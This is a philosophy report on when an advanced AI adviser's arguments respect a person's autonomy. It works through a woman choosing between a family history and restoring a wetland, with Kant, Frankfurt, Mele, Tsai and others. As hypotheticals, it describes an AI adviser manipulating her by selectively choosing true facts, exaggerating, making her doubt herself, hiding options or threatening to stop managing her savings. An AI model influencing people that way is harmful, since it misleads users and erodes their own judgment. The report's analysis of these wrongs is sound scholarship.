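# Persuasion by a Superior Adviser: When Is an Endorsement Won by Good Arguments One's Own?

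## The question and the terms it needs

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons. Philosophers usually treat it as the harmless kind of influence, in contrast to manipulation and coercion, because they think a person who has only heard reasons can still make up her own mind. This is easiest to accept when both parties reason about equally well. But parents, doctors, teachers and experts often reason better than the people they advise, at least on their own subject, and an advanced AI system might do so on nearly every subject, including how a person should live. In this report, a superior adviser is one that finds, weighs and presents reasons much better than the person it advises. The question is whether such an adviser respects a person's autonomy when its arguments lead her to take up a way of living, and whether her approval of that life is her own.

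### One case in three versions

Mara no longer needs paid work. She has been planning to write a history of her family, and she asks an AI adviser how to spend the next ten years. The adviser argues that she should restore a drained wetland near her town instead. Over several weeks she comes to agree. She sets the history aside, and she now wants to be someone who spends a decade restoring a wetland. The adviser tells her nothing false, and its reasons are good.

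In version A, Mara can test every reason herself. The adviser points out that she is happiest outdoors and in company, and that the restoration needs about ten years of steady attention, which nobody else nearby can give. She knows the first point from her own life and can check the rest with neighbours and a local ecologist. She can also make the case for the family history and compare it with the adviser's argument.

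In version B, the argument is longer and draws on hydrology and on research into how people's interests change after they retire. Mara follows each step, and each seems right to her. But she cannot tell what the adviser left out or how a good critic would reply. If ecologists had grounds to doubt that marshes of this kind recover within a decade, she would not learn this from the conversation.

In version C, she cannot follow the argument at all. She accepts its conclusion because the adviser is usually right. It has advised her well about her health and savings, and she sees no reason to stop trusting it.

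The versions differ in how far Mara can evaluate the argument independently, which means judging whether it is sound and what it leaves out without relying on the adviser. In version A she can do both. In version B she can judge the steps but not the omissions. In version C she defers, which means she accepts a conclusion because a trusted source holds it, not because she sees why it is true. She also defers somewhat in version B, though less visibly, because she trusts that nothing important is missing.

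### Autonomy and endorsement

An autonomous person governs her life by attitudes and judgments that are her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competency conditions and authenticity conditions. Competency conditions cover rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions cover whether the desires and values that a person acts on belong to her in the right way. Mara is competent in all three versions, and there is no need to doubt that she is autonomous overall. But a person can be autonomous in general and still lack autonomy over one part of her life, as some addicted smokers lack it over their smoking. The question here is whether Mara is autonomous in her commitment to the wetland.

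"Autonomy" can mean several things. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, distinguishes personal autonomy, in which a person's most cherished values determine her conduct, from rational autonomy, in which she acts on what she believes to be the weightiest reasons. A person usually has both. But if a superior adviser convinced Mara that the reasons favour the wetland, and she acted on them while still caring more about the family history, she would have rational autonomy without personal autonomy. Her actual case is harder to judge because her values also change, and she comes to endorse the new life.

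Endorsement is a person's reflective approval of a desire, goal or value as one to live by. The best-known version of the idea comes from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971). Frankfurt calls desires to have or be rid of other desires second-order desires. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has a second-order volition. Frankfurt illustrates this with two drug addicts who both give in to their cravings. One hates the craving and wants the desire to abstain to win, so he can reasonably say that he takes the drug against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", does not care which desire wins. Mara, unlike the wanton, does care. She still feels the pull of the family papers, but she wants the desire to restore the marsh to govern her next ten years. On Frankfurt's hierarchical view, this makes that desire more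 truly hers.

Frankfurt holds that the origins of a desire do not matter, and he also places very few conditions on the grounds for approving it. A person may form a second-order volition capriciously, on any basis or none. In a footnote he imagines someone who admires another man so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desires move that man. Frankfurt sets this aside as a non-standard case, but it is not far from Mara's position in version C. Critics of the hierarchical view have objected that whatever distorted a person's desires may equally have distorted her approval of them, and that checking the approval by a still higher approval starts a regress. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment ends the regress. Other philosophers add conditions on how the person came to reflect as she does, and under such conditions an adviser's conduct could affect whether the endorsement is hers.

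### What counts as rational persuasion

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, offer a definition precise enough to test the three versions against. A speaker rationally persuades a listener to adopt an attitude if:

- (i) the speaker brings it about that the listener adopts the attitude;
- (ii) the speaker does this only by giving the listener reasons for it;
- (iii) the listener adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons;
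- (iv) the speaker intends all of the above.

These four conditions are jointly sufficient for rational persuasion, but Mitchell and Douglas do not insist that each is necessary. They take a reason to be a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, so a convincing falsehood is not a reason. They also take giving a reason to mean stating it openly. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, finds the requirement to state reasons openly too narrow, since a film of a factory farm with hardly any narration can give its viewers reasons to think factory farming wrong. Mara's adviser states its reasons, so that dispute does not affect her case.

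The following example illustrates condition (iii). Someone calls a friend and urges her to replace her phone because it is insecure. She does not care about security, but during the call she notices how poor the sound is and decides to buy a new phone. The caller has not rationally persuaded her, because she changed her mind on account of the poor sound and not the reasons the caller gave.

If we set aside whether an AI can intend anything, Version A easily meets the definition. Version B meets it too, because Mara recognises the reasons the adviser gives and takes up the wetland because of them. None of the four conditions requires that she could have caught a bad argument or that she has heard the other side. Mitchell and Douglas accept this consequence. In their example, Daphne knows that a shop is closed and wants Charles to think it is open, so she tells him only truths: the shop normally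 opens at this hour, the sign in the window confirms it, and none of the customers she spoke to mentioned a closure. She has rationally persuaded him of a falsehood. They think she may have wronged him, because inducing a mistake is one of several features that can make even rational persuasion wrong. An adviser can therefore fully meet the definition and still behave badly.

Version C seems to fail condition (iii). The adviser stated its reasons, but Mara could not follow them and was persuaded by its record instead, like the friend on the telephone. A good record is arguably itself a reason to believe the adviser, and one that Mara recognises. If the adviser had cited its record and she had accepted the conclusion on that ground, the first three conditions might all hold. But the record supports only the belief that the wetland is the better choice. She cannot learn from it what is good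 about a restored marsh, and it is far from obvious that she can reflectively approve of a life on that basis. Because Mitchell and Douglas offer only sufficient conditions, this failure means that version C is not a clear case of rational persuasion, but it does not settle what version C is.

Manipulation is the hardest of several related kinds of influence to distinguish from persuasion, because philosophers have no agreed definition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Manipulation can be summarized as influence that works by misleading a person, bypassing her reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it. A superior adviser could easily use one tactic on the encyclopedia's list, which is to make someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely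 on the adviser's. If Mara's adviser kept bringing up projects she had abandoned, until she no longer trusted her wish to write the history, it would be manipulating her even if every reminder were accurate.

A threat does give someone a reason, in a sense. If the adviser said it would stop managing Mara's savings unless she chose the wetland, she would have a reason to choose it. But the adviser would have created that reason instead of pointing to one that already existed, and Mitchell and Douglas exclude threats and bribes on this ground.

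Bare testimony is a conclusion supported only by the speaker's word, such as "The wetland would suit you better." McKenna's draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?* describes a person so deferential to a political commentator that learning the commentator's opinion about taxes settles her own. The commentator influences her a great deal but has not persuaded her. Version C is similar, except that the testimony comes with an argument the listener cannot use.

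Teaching differs from persuasion in its aim. A persuader tries to bring the listener to one particular view. A tutor might show Mara how marshes hold floodwater and how to date old letters without wanting her to choose either project. If the lessons lead her to choose the wetland, the tutor still has not persuaded her to choose it.

### Whether an AI can intend to persuade

Condition (iv) is a problem when the adviser is an AI. As McKenna points out, persuasion is by definition intentional, and many people find it reasonable to think that AI systems have no intentions because they have no mental states. If AI systems have no intentions, Mara's adviser cannot persuade her of anything, and even version A falls outside the definition.

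One option is to drop the requirement. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote a definition of AI persuasion that does so: "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users". This is broad enough to cover a navigation system that reports a traffic jam, and it would remove the distinction between persuading Mara and merely informing her.

Another is to argue that AI systems do have intentions, which depends largely on what having an intention requires. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts Daniel Dennett's test, on which a system has goals if ascribing them lets us predict its behaviour reliably, with Jerry Fodor's, on which goals must be real internal states that cause the behaviour. Mara's adviser might easily pass Dennett's test, since assuming that it aims to convince her could predict its next message very well. To show that it passes Fodor's, someone would have to find the state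 inside the model. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), forming an intention commits an agent to a course of action and closes off alternatives, and it is unclear whether a chatbot trained to choose high-reward outputs commits itself to anything. This doubt would be weaker for an AI agent that drew up a plan and kept to it through a long task. Tiehen (2026) argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models cannot have the communicative intentions that speech acts require, because they lack the capacity to attribute mental states to others. Good scores on tests of that capacity do not persuade Tiehen otherwise, because the models may achieve them by a different mechanism from the one humans use.

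McKenna takes neither route and treats AI as a technology of persuasion, comparable to radio or television. The intention then belongs to the "purveyor", the person or company that deploys the system intending to bring people to adopt attitudes for reasons. This solution fits a political campaign with a fixed message well, but it fits Mara's adviser less well, because nobody at the company that runs it has heard of her wetland. McKenna sees the difficulty and suggests that it may be enough for the purveyor to intend that users adopt some attitude for some reasons. But condition (iv), as Mitchell and Douglas wrote it, concerns the particular attitude that the listener adopts, and such a general intention does not connect anyone to the choice of the marsh over the family history. Supposing that either the adviser or its purveyor satisfies the condition does little harm to the comparison of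 the three versions, because they differ only in what Mara can do with the argument.

### Respect and ownership

Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings of "autonomy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the subject. One is a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself, and another is the actual condition of governing oneself. Whether the adviser respected Mara's autonomy is a question about the first, and the answer depends on how it treated her. The question of whether the endorsement is hers concerns the second. That depends on how she holds it, which can change long after the conversation.

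The two questions can have different answers. In version C, Mara might have asked for the adviser's opinion, and the adviser might have offered to explain at any length, warned her that she was taking its word, and urged her to wait a year. It is hard to find disrespect in this. Yet a philosopher who thinks that people must understand a value to make it their own will still deny that the endorsement is hers.

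Now suppose that the adviser won Mara over by exaggerating how much she would enjoy the first season, which was manipulation. She works on the marsh for three years, learns the ecology, finds out about the exaggeration, weighs the family history again and stays. Her endorsement now has a good claim to be her own, even though the adviser wronged her. McKenna's 2025 paper similarly separates the kind of persuasion a speaker uses from the rationality of the change of mind that follows. People can respond rationally to an appeal that was not rational persuasion.

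Sarah Buss would separate respect and autonomy further. In a paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, she argues that manipulators typically leave their victims to make their own choices, and that the duty not to manipulate has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. If she is right, an adviser could fail to treat Mara as it should without diminishing Mara's autonomy. Buss's opponents could reply that false beliefs make a person worse at achieving the ends she has autonomously chosen, and that this is a loss of autonomy of some kind.

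The doubt about AI intentions mostly affects the question of respect. If neither the adviser nor its purveyor meant to steer Mara towards the wetland in particular, it is unclear who could have failed to respect her by steering her there. Her position hardly changes, because in version B she still cannot say what the adviser left out.

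## The case that sound reasons leave a person free

Many philosophers would say that Mara's adviser did nothing to make her less free, and they could reach that view by either of two independent arguments. The older one, from Immanuel Kant, is that someone who openly gives a person sound reasons respects her as able to decide for herself. The newer one, from Harry Frankfurt, is that Mara's approval of the wetland life is her own because she stands behind it, whatever led her to it.

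### The Kantian argument

The argument about respect has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Persons have the capacity to choose their own ends and to act on reasons.
2. To respect a person is to influence her only through that capacity.
3. Someone who openly gives a person sound reasons influences her only through that capacity.
4. So someone who openly gives a person sound reasons respects her autonomy.

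The first two premises rest on Kant's formula of humanity, one of his several statements of the basic principle of morality. The formula requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always as an end and never as a means only". Korsgaard explains in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that "humanity" here means the capacity to choose ends by reasoning. Kant therefore wants to protect people's power to decide, which is different from their welfare.

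Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise that he does not mean to keep. Kant says the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this treatment and cannot contain the end of the action in himself, which means roughly that he cannot share the borrower's purpose. Korsgaard reads "cannot" strictly, so it does not matter whether the lender would mind. If you steal something that I was about to give you, we both wanted you to have it, but you have still used me as a mere means, because I had no chance to decide. To assent to what another person is doing, I must know what is going on and have some power over it. Deception takes away that knowledge and coercion that power, so I cannot assent to an action that works only because I am ignorant or powerless.

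Sound reasons openly given seem to pass this test. Suppose Mara knows that the adviser wants to convince her that the wetland is the better plan, and that she can end the conversation whenever she likes. The adviser can still give her the same reasons. If it had been exaggerating the pleasures of the first season, it could not continue in the same way, because exaggeration stops working once the listener knows about it.

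The adviser's superiority makes no difference to this. On Korsgaard's reading, a person never loses the right to reason out for herself what to do, even if her judgment is poor. The adviser may therefore argue with Mara if it thinks she is making a mistake, but it may not trick or force her. Once it has made a straightforward appeal to her reason, she is responsible for what she does next, whereas a liar takes control of the outcome and is responsible for it.

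But Kant asks for more than true statements. Korsgaard thinks a person fails to be frank if they withhold something, or even emphasize something, to make sure they get the reaction they want. She describes the deceiver as working another person's reason like a machine, by deciding which levers to pull. A superior adviser could do this without saying anything false, by predicting which dozen facts about marshes and retirement would move Mara most and giving her only those. We can apply the test by asking what would happen if the adviser told her how it had chosen them. In version A, the admission would barely weaken its influence, because she can check each point and make the opposing case herself. In version B, the admission might end its influence, since she has been trusting that nothing important is missing. The adviser would then have been relying on her ignorance, and premise 3 would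 be false of what it did. For the argument to work, "openly" has to cover how the adviser selected its reasons as well as the reasons themselves.

### Why arguing is not usually paternalistic

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), reached a similar position without Kant's premises. He held that a person's own good does not justify compelling him, though it is a good reason for remonstrating, reasoning, persuading or entreating. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, takes this list as a clue to what is wrong with paternalism. Cholbi argues that paternalists wrong a person by the way they treat her will, rather than by restricting her liberty. They believe that she is less competent, so they put their own judgment in place of hers.

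On Cholbi's account, rational persuasion is usually not paternalistic. A persuader who sincerely offers reasons shows at least minimal confidence in the listener's rational powers and gives her an opportunity to exercise them. A paternalist must both believe that his judgment is better than hers and act on that belief by substituting his judgment for hers. The superior adviser correctly believes that it reasons better than Mara, but if it argues and then accepts her answer, it has not substituted its judgment for hers. Mara's consent to some treatment can also defeat the charge of paternalism, even when the other party still thinks its own judgment is better.

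Cholbi treats the willingness to argue only as evidence of respect. A person might choose argument just because it is the most convenient way to get a result, and Cholbi accepts George Tsai's point that pressure or bad timing can make even good reasons disrespectful. This caveat matters more for a superior adviser than for a parent or a doctor. When a father argues with his grown daughter, he shows some trust in her by taking a real risk that she will say no. An adviser that nearly always wins takes hardly any risk, so although it may still respect Mara, its choice of argument over other methods is much weaker evidence that it does.

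Cholbi's account of paternalism also applies to omissions. He divides practical reason into three powers: recognising ends as worth considering, choosing among them, and carrying out the choice. In his example, a recovered alcoholic wants her adult child not to drink. She could hide a friend's invitation to a bar, exaggerate the dangers of alcohol, or arrange things so that her child never thinks of drinking as an option. Cholbi thinks the last is the most objectionable as paternalism, because whoever controls which options a person considers also shapes every later choice among them. He also allows that simply withholding information can be paternalistic. If Mara's adviser kept quiet about a third project that she would have liked, because it judged the wetland better for her, it would interfere with her power to recognise ends, the most basic of the three, even if every reason it gave her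 was good.

### Kant's contrast between persuasion and conviction

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguishes two ways of holding something to be true. Conviction (*Überzeugung*) rests on a ground that is valid for everyone who has reason. Persuasion (*Überredung*), which he disapproved of, rests on a ground that lies only in the special character of the person judging, who mistakes it for an objective one. What philosophers now call rational persuasion should, when it goes well, produce conviction in Kant's sense.

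Some of Mara's reasons concern her own character, such as her being happiest outdoors. This does not make them private in Kant's sense, because anyone who knew this about her could see that it counts in favour of the wetland. The adviser's confident manner, for example, would be a private ground if Mara took being impressed by it as a sign that the argument was good.

The two states feel the same from the inside, so Kant proposes an external test in the *Critique*: present one's grounds to other people and see whether they have the same effect on them. He also proposes a bet to test how firmly someone believes. A man who seems certain may willingly risk one ducat but discover his doubts when asked for ten. Kant says we become very diffident if we imagine staking the happiness of our whole life. Mara's stake is closer to this than to a ducat, since she is about to spend ten years on the conclusion.

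Gava, in *Kant on Conviction and Persuasion*, argues that the contrast depends on whether a person has correctly assessed her grounds. On this reading, someone can be "persuaded" even of a tentative opinion if she thinks her grounds support it better than they do. Gava's main evidence is what Kant says about verisimilitude, or the mere appearance of truth. To judge how probable something is, a person must compare her grounds with those that would be sufficient for certainty. With verisimilitude, she can compare the grounds in favour only with whatever grounds against she happens to have. Mara is in roughly this position in version B. She has heard many reasons for the wetland and few against it, and she does not know how much a complete case would contain. Gava notes that Kant allowed such grounds to support a provisional judgment, especially if the person is aware that they can mislead.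 Mara could reasonably begin work on the marsh for a season, but her grounds do not support a settled commitment to ten years.

Asking other people is a good safeguard against a weakness peculiar to Mara, but it will not detect one that everybody shares. Proops points out in *Kant on Enlightenment* that Kant thought the opinions of others are no check in metaphysics, because human beings are often subject to the same deception there. If the adviser's argument contained a gap that nearly all human readers would miss, Mara's neighbours would find it as convincing as she did.

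### Does the origin of an attitude matter?

Even if the adviser did respect her, whether the new commitment is Mara's own is a separate question, and Frankfurt's answer does not depend on how good the adviser's reasons were. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), he argues that when a person identifies with what moves her to act, it is irrelevant how she came to identify with it. On his view, a desire is hers because of the present structure of her will. Mara's endorsement is therefore her own in versions A, B and C, since in each she wholeheartedly wants her desire to restore the marsh to be the one she acts on.

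Nobody chooses the parents, teachers and accidents that first gave her values, so if a value had to come from a source the person controlled, no one would own any. Frankfurt did set one limit, which he explained by imagining two ways a manipulator could control someone's mind. If the manipulator adjusts each thought and desire from moment to moment, the victim is a puppet, and nothing of her own connects one moment of her life to the next. If he gives her a stable character and then leaves her alone, she can be responsible for what she does with it. By this standard, it would matter whether Mara takes the wetland project and develops it on her own or goes back to the adviser every morning to learn what she wants that day.

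Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known counterexample. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires experts to find out what drives Ann. Without Beth's knowledge, they erase the values that compete with philosophy and implant Ann's in their place. Beth wakes up as Ann's psychological twin. The change surprises her, but on reflection she finds that her new values fully support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces it.

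Ann's and Beth's wills now have the same structure, so Frankfurt has to give the same verdict on both. He accepted this, writing in a later reply to critics that a person given a new character by a manipulator is responsible for the conduct that results from it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Most readers find it hard to agree that Beth's devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's. If they are right, the history of an attitude matters, and we need to say which histories make an attitude less one's own.

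Mele proposes that a new value is not a person's own when the influence that produced it bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values. The bypassing must also leave her practically unable to give the value up, and she must not have arranged it herself. Gerald Dworkin's similar requirement of procedural independence rules out identifications that a person formed through manipulation or deception.

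Mara does much better than Beth on Mele's proposal. In version A she used the capacities that the dean's experts bypassed in Beth. She also spent several weeks changing her mind, remembers how she did it, and can retrace her steps if the marsh disappoints her. The adviser engaged those capacities in version B too, but Mara heard mostly one side and so had less to weigh. In version C the argument bypassed her understanding, but she had decided to rely on the adviser after judging its record. To that extent she arranged the bypassing herself, and she can still drop the project later. So even version C does not meet Mele's conditions for losing ownership of the endorsement. But those conditions describe only one way to lose it, and a critic who thinks ownership requires understanding will say that the endorsement in version C is not hers because she does not understand the argument for it.

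### Arguments that one cannot resist

An argument might be so good that the listener cannot really reject it, and it is not obvious which side of Mele's line such a case falls on. Robert Nozick raised this worry in the introduction to *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He noticed that philosophers describe good arguments in violent terms, as powerful or knockdown and as forcing you to a conclusion. He imagined an argument so strong that it sets up reverberations in the brain and kills anyone who refuses to accept it. That listener could still choose to defy the argument, as he could defy a robber, but a perfect argument would leave him no choice. Nozick asked whether this is "a nice way to behave toward someone."

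Someone who understands Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers cannot help believing the conclusion. Yet few people would say that the proof bypassed her reason, because her understanding made the belief unavoidable. If Euclid had made a mistake, she might well have spotted it and remained unconvinced. The experts who changed Beth, by contrast, could have implanted a passion for stamp collecting just as easily, and nothing in her own thinking would have stopped them. A person's freedom therefore depends on whether a bad argument would have failed to move her, however strong the good one was.

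By this standard, Mara fully uses her capacities in version A, because she would probably catch a bad reason. In version B she might have caught a false step, but not a misleading omission. In version C the adviser could have recommended the family history, or almost anything else, with the same success. An argument she cannot resist therefore threatens her freedom only to the extent that she could not have resisted a bad one either.

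Practical arguments leave a listener freer than proofs do, which should ease Nozick's worry a little. Mara could agree that the reasons favour the wetland and still write the family history, because she loves it and thinks it good enough. Someone who has understood Euclid's proof about prime numbers has no comparable freedom. But Nozick objected less to the listener's state than to the speaker's purpose, which is to get people to believe something whether or not they want to. He preferred explanation, in which a philosopher shows how something could be true without trying to force anyone to accept it.

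### Price's objection and Galley's reply

Terry Price makes a related complaint about rational persuasion in *Leadership and the Ethics of Influence* (2020), to which Galley replies in *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026). Unlike a teacher, a persuader wants acceptance and gives reasons to get it. Price fears that the listener will then defer to the persuader's judgment instead of thinking the matter through, so that the persuader has in effect decided for her. If he is right, premise 3 of the Kantian argument is false in an important class of cases, because open and sound reasons can move a person by leading her to defer.

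Galley answers that Price has confused persuasion with something else. He distinguishes two cases in which a mother, Agnes, wants her daughter Olivia to become a vegan. In the first, Agnes presents a large amount of scientific evidence about animal suffering and the environment. She doubts that Olivia will see why it supports giving up animal products entirely rather than just eating less of them, but she does not mind as long as Olivia agrees. Galley calls this *blunt deference*. In the second, Agnes wants Olivia to understand why the evidence supports the conclusion, but she refuses to listen to any counterarguments. Galley calls this *subtle deference*.

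In Galley's view, blunt deference undermines the listener's autonomy, but it is not persuasion. A persuader wants the listener to change her mind because she appreciates the reasons, and someone who doesn't care whether she does is attempting something closer to manipulation. Galley borrows Sarah McGrath's distinction between transparent evidence, which shows why a claim is true, as a proof does, and opaque evidence, which shows only that it is true. If an exam asks you to prove a theorem, you can infer that the theorem is true, because examiners seldom ask for proofs of falsehoods, but you don't learn why. Persuasion, properly understood, aims to give the listener transparent evidence. Subtle deference meets this condition, so Olivia can still exercise her rational autonomy, although Agnes fails to respect her in another way by treating reason-giving as one-sided.

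The reply works well against the claim that all persuaders want deference. A persuader can want someone to agree and also want her to agree for the right reasons, and many do. The reply is weaker as a defence of the listener. Galley concedes that Olivia may defer even when Agnes hoped that she would understand. He calls this inadvertent deference and says that the persuasion did not cause it. That may clear Agnes, who could not have known, but Olivia has still lost what Price was worried about. A superior adviser also has less claim to this excuse, because it could probably predict how much of an argument Mara will grasp. If it gives her the full hydrology in version C while expecting her to be lost by the second page, and does not care, this is blunt deference by Galley's definition. If it cares and has warned her that she is taking its word, she is still deferring, but the adviser has not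 disguised her deference as persuasion.

Version B falls between Galley's categories. The adviser expects Mara to see how each reason supports the wetland, and she does, so her evidence on that point is transparent. Her only evidence that no strong objection exists is the adviser's silence, which is opaque. One could say that the adviser has persuaded her that there are good reasons for the wetland, but that she has deferred to the adviser on whether those reasons are decisive.

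### Kant against letting a book do one's thinking

Kant would have wanted the adviser to respect Mara, but he also made demands on the person advised. His *What is Enlightenment?* (1784) defines enlightenment as release from a self-incurred immaturity, and immaturity as the inability to use one's understanding "without direction from another". He mocks people who find this state comfortable because they can leave their understanding to a book, their conscience to a pastor and their diet to a doctor, and pay others to do the thinking. An adviser that works out how Mara should spend ten years would belong on this list.

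Proops finds two kinds of immaturity in the essay, which match two images that Kant takes from the nursery. A toddler in a baby walker cannot yet walk unaided. The corresponding adult, strictly speaking, does not think about the matter at all, because he forms his belief without appreciating the reasons for it. A child in leading strings can walk, but an adult behind him steers. The corresponding adult can see reasons for himself but lets someone else guide him. Version C resembles the baby walker, and version B resembles the leading strings because Mara takes every step herself along a route that the adviser chose.

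Version A is different, even though Mara would never have thought of the wetland without the adviser. Kant did not think a person has to start from nothing. He said remembering David Hume had woken him from his dogmatic slumber, and Proops treats this awakening as a stage in Kant's emergence from immaturity. Kant also allowed people to use ready-made formulas, provided they had first thought them through. Mara does this when she tests the adviser's reasons against her own life and against the case for the family history.

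Whether Kant must condemn versions B and C depends partly on what kind of question Mara is asking. He had no general objection to relying on testimony. In an example Proops cites, a person can come to know of a great man's death from letters if the local authorities then announce the burial. Following a suggestion by Axel Gelfert, Proops concludes that Kant permitted reliance on testimony about empirical matters but rejected it for anything a person could work out by reason alone, which for Kant included morality. Mara may therefore take the adviser's word on how fast a marsh recovers, which is clearly an empirical matter, but not on whether she has a duty to restore one, which is a moral matter. Her actual question, which of two permissible lives would be better for her, is neither of these. Kant thought people learn about happiness largely from experience, so the rule about testimony might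 let her defer. But a patient's diet is also an empirical matter, and Kant ridicules the patient who lets a physician decide it. Proops thinks Kant went too far in that example and that the pastor and the book are better ones. A plan for ten years of one's life seems closer to a matter of conscience than to a diet, though Kant's texts do not settle this.

He did describe a way to use other people's opinions without becoming immature. We should imagine ourselves in their position and give their views some weight. Proops explains that this differs from immaturity because we don't hand the matter over to any single person and still have to judge how much each opinion is worth. In version B, Mara could treat the adviser's case as one opinion among several, and also ask for the opinions of an ecologist and someone who has regretted a similar project.

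In version C this would help Mara less, because she could not follow the experts' disagreement any better than the original argument. But Kant probably could not blame her. He calls immaturity self-incurred when a person has enough reason and lacks only the resolution to use it, and he names laziness and cowardice as the usual causes. His remedy is courage, but Mara may be courageous and still unable to follow the hydrology.

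## The case that giving good reasons can be paternalistic

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) argues that you can give someone nothing but good reasons and still treat her like a child who cannot look after herself. He disagrees with the view, held by Cholbi and many others, that arguing with someone is usually not paternalistic.

### Peter and Claire

In Tsai's main example, Peter learns that his daughter Claire has been admitted to several law schools and several philosophy doctoral programmes. He worries that she will not consider everything she should and will choose wrongly. He strongly prefers law and is not open to her changing his mind. That same evening, he presents her with income statistics, placement data, job prospects and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He tells her plainly that he wants her to choose law. She does not have to decide for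 another month.

Peter is as open as the Kantian argument requires. We can assume that his figures are accurate, and Claire knows exactly why he is showing them to her. Tsai thinks he treats her paternalistically all the same, because his conduct meets three conditions that are together sufficient for paternalism:

- distrust: he speaks out of concern for her and because he doubts that she can find and weigh the evidence herself;
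- insult: he conveys this doubt to her, directly or indirectly;
- intrusion: he takes away an opportunity for her to work through the reasons independently, on a decision that is hers.

We can distrust either a person's judgment or her will. In an example from Galley, a family confronts a man called Tim about his drinking. They doubt that he will stop by himself, but they still trust his judgment, because they expect him to see that they are right. Peter doubts Claire's judgment, and she can tell from the timing and amount of his evidence, which he presents as if she would never have thought to look up what lawyers earn.

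The intrusion is harder to see because Claire ends the evening with more information. But she loses the chance to find out what matters to her before someone else has sorted the considerations. Tsai thinks this chance is especially important for questions about what sort of life to lead. We need some room to work these out for ourselves, at least at first, and without it our decisions can be "less fully our own". A good philosophy teacher gives her students this room when she keeps her opinion of an idea to herself until they have had time to think about it.

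### Where the wrong lies

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but disputes Tsai's explanation. Davis takes Tsai to hold that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, and argues instead that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will.

The two explanations lead to different verdicts if we change the example. Suppose Claire hates research and has asked her father, Peter, to collect all the figures that evening. She does less of the work herself, so some of what Tsai values may be missing, but Peter does nothing against her will. Now suppose she has asked him not to mention law school until the weekend, and he mentions one helpful statistic before then. This hardly affects how far she shapes her own life, but it is plainly against her will. In both cases,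 Davis seems to better explain whether Peter respects her. Tsai's concern with working things out for oneself may still matter for whether the decision is fully hers.

Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, which means roughly that the persuader interferes in someone's inquiry for the good of that inquiry. This fits part of what Peter does, since he leaves all of Claire's options open but takes over her investigation of them. It fits his motive less well, because he cares more about where she ends up than about how well informed she is. Still, it shows how an adviser could interfere with a person without closing off any options.

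Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, looks at real conversations between doctors and patients. Among about 200 video-recorded consultations at a Norwegian hospital, ten involved a patient who expressed reluctance about the doctor's suggestions. Fleisje discusses three of them:

- A doctor advised a pregnant woman to have a caesarean, because labour might rupture her womb, but said the hospital would try to arrange a vaginal birth if she wanted one. She chose the caesarean. Fleisje calls this *recommending*.
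- A cancer patient had to choose between two equally effective drugs. She feared the numbness that one of them causes. Her doctor explained how to avoid severe numbness and why the other drug was riskier for her, and she changed her mind. Fleisje calls this *convincing*.
- A man awaiting surgery for a kidney stone dreaded having a needle in his spine and wanted a general anaesthetic. The doctor took his fears seriously but kept arguing for the spinal block. He finally consented, with hesitation, though he still seemed to prefer the anaesthetic. Fleisje calls this *persuading*.

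Fleisje thinks only persuading, in this special sense, is generally paternalistic. Fleisje's "convincing" is close to what most philosophers call rational persuasion, so the paper largely defends rational persuasion by doctors. Fleisje also gives distrust a much smaller role than Tsai does. Doctors who think their medical judgment is better than their patients' are usually right, and even doctors who are not at all paternalistic think this. Fleisje objects to the doctor's refusal to let the patient's preference decide. In many cases the larger wrong is that the patient then undergoes a treatment he does not want, a view close to Davis's.

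It is unclear whether the cancer patient accepted the doctor's reasons or simply trusted the doctor. When she agreed to the drug, she added that the doctor was the one with "the competence and experience". Fleisje concedes that a doctor cannot know for certain which has happened, and that a mere recommendation from someone in authority can be harder to resist than an argument. A superior adviser would have this problem with nearly everyone it talked to. It might suggest the wetland to Mara as one idea among many, and she might drop the family history by the next morning.

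### Alice and Bertha

Paternalism is only one way for persuasion to go wrong. Mitchell and Douglas collect five features that philosophers have used to explain what is wrong with coercion, manipulation and similar kinds of influence. They assume that an influence is wrong, at least to some extent, if it does any of the following:

- interferes with the person's autonomy;
- induces her to make a mistake;
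- treats her as less than a moral or rational equal;
- harms her;
- comes from someone who lacks the standing to influence her in that way.

Standing is easiest to understand in the case of blame. A soldier may deserve blame for carrying out an immoral order, but the officer who gave the order lacks the standing to blame him.

Mitchell and Douglas then describe Bertha, who has just discovered that she is pregnant and does not know whether to have an abortion. She does not feel ready to be a mother, but she has always wanted children and has some moral qualms. Alice, an acquaintance, has a strong opinion about what Bertha should do and good reasons that Bertha would find convincing, but Bertha has not asked for them. If Alice offers them at once, she may lack standing to do so, because Bertha has not had time to think and because the two are not close.

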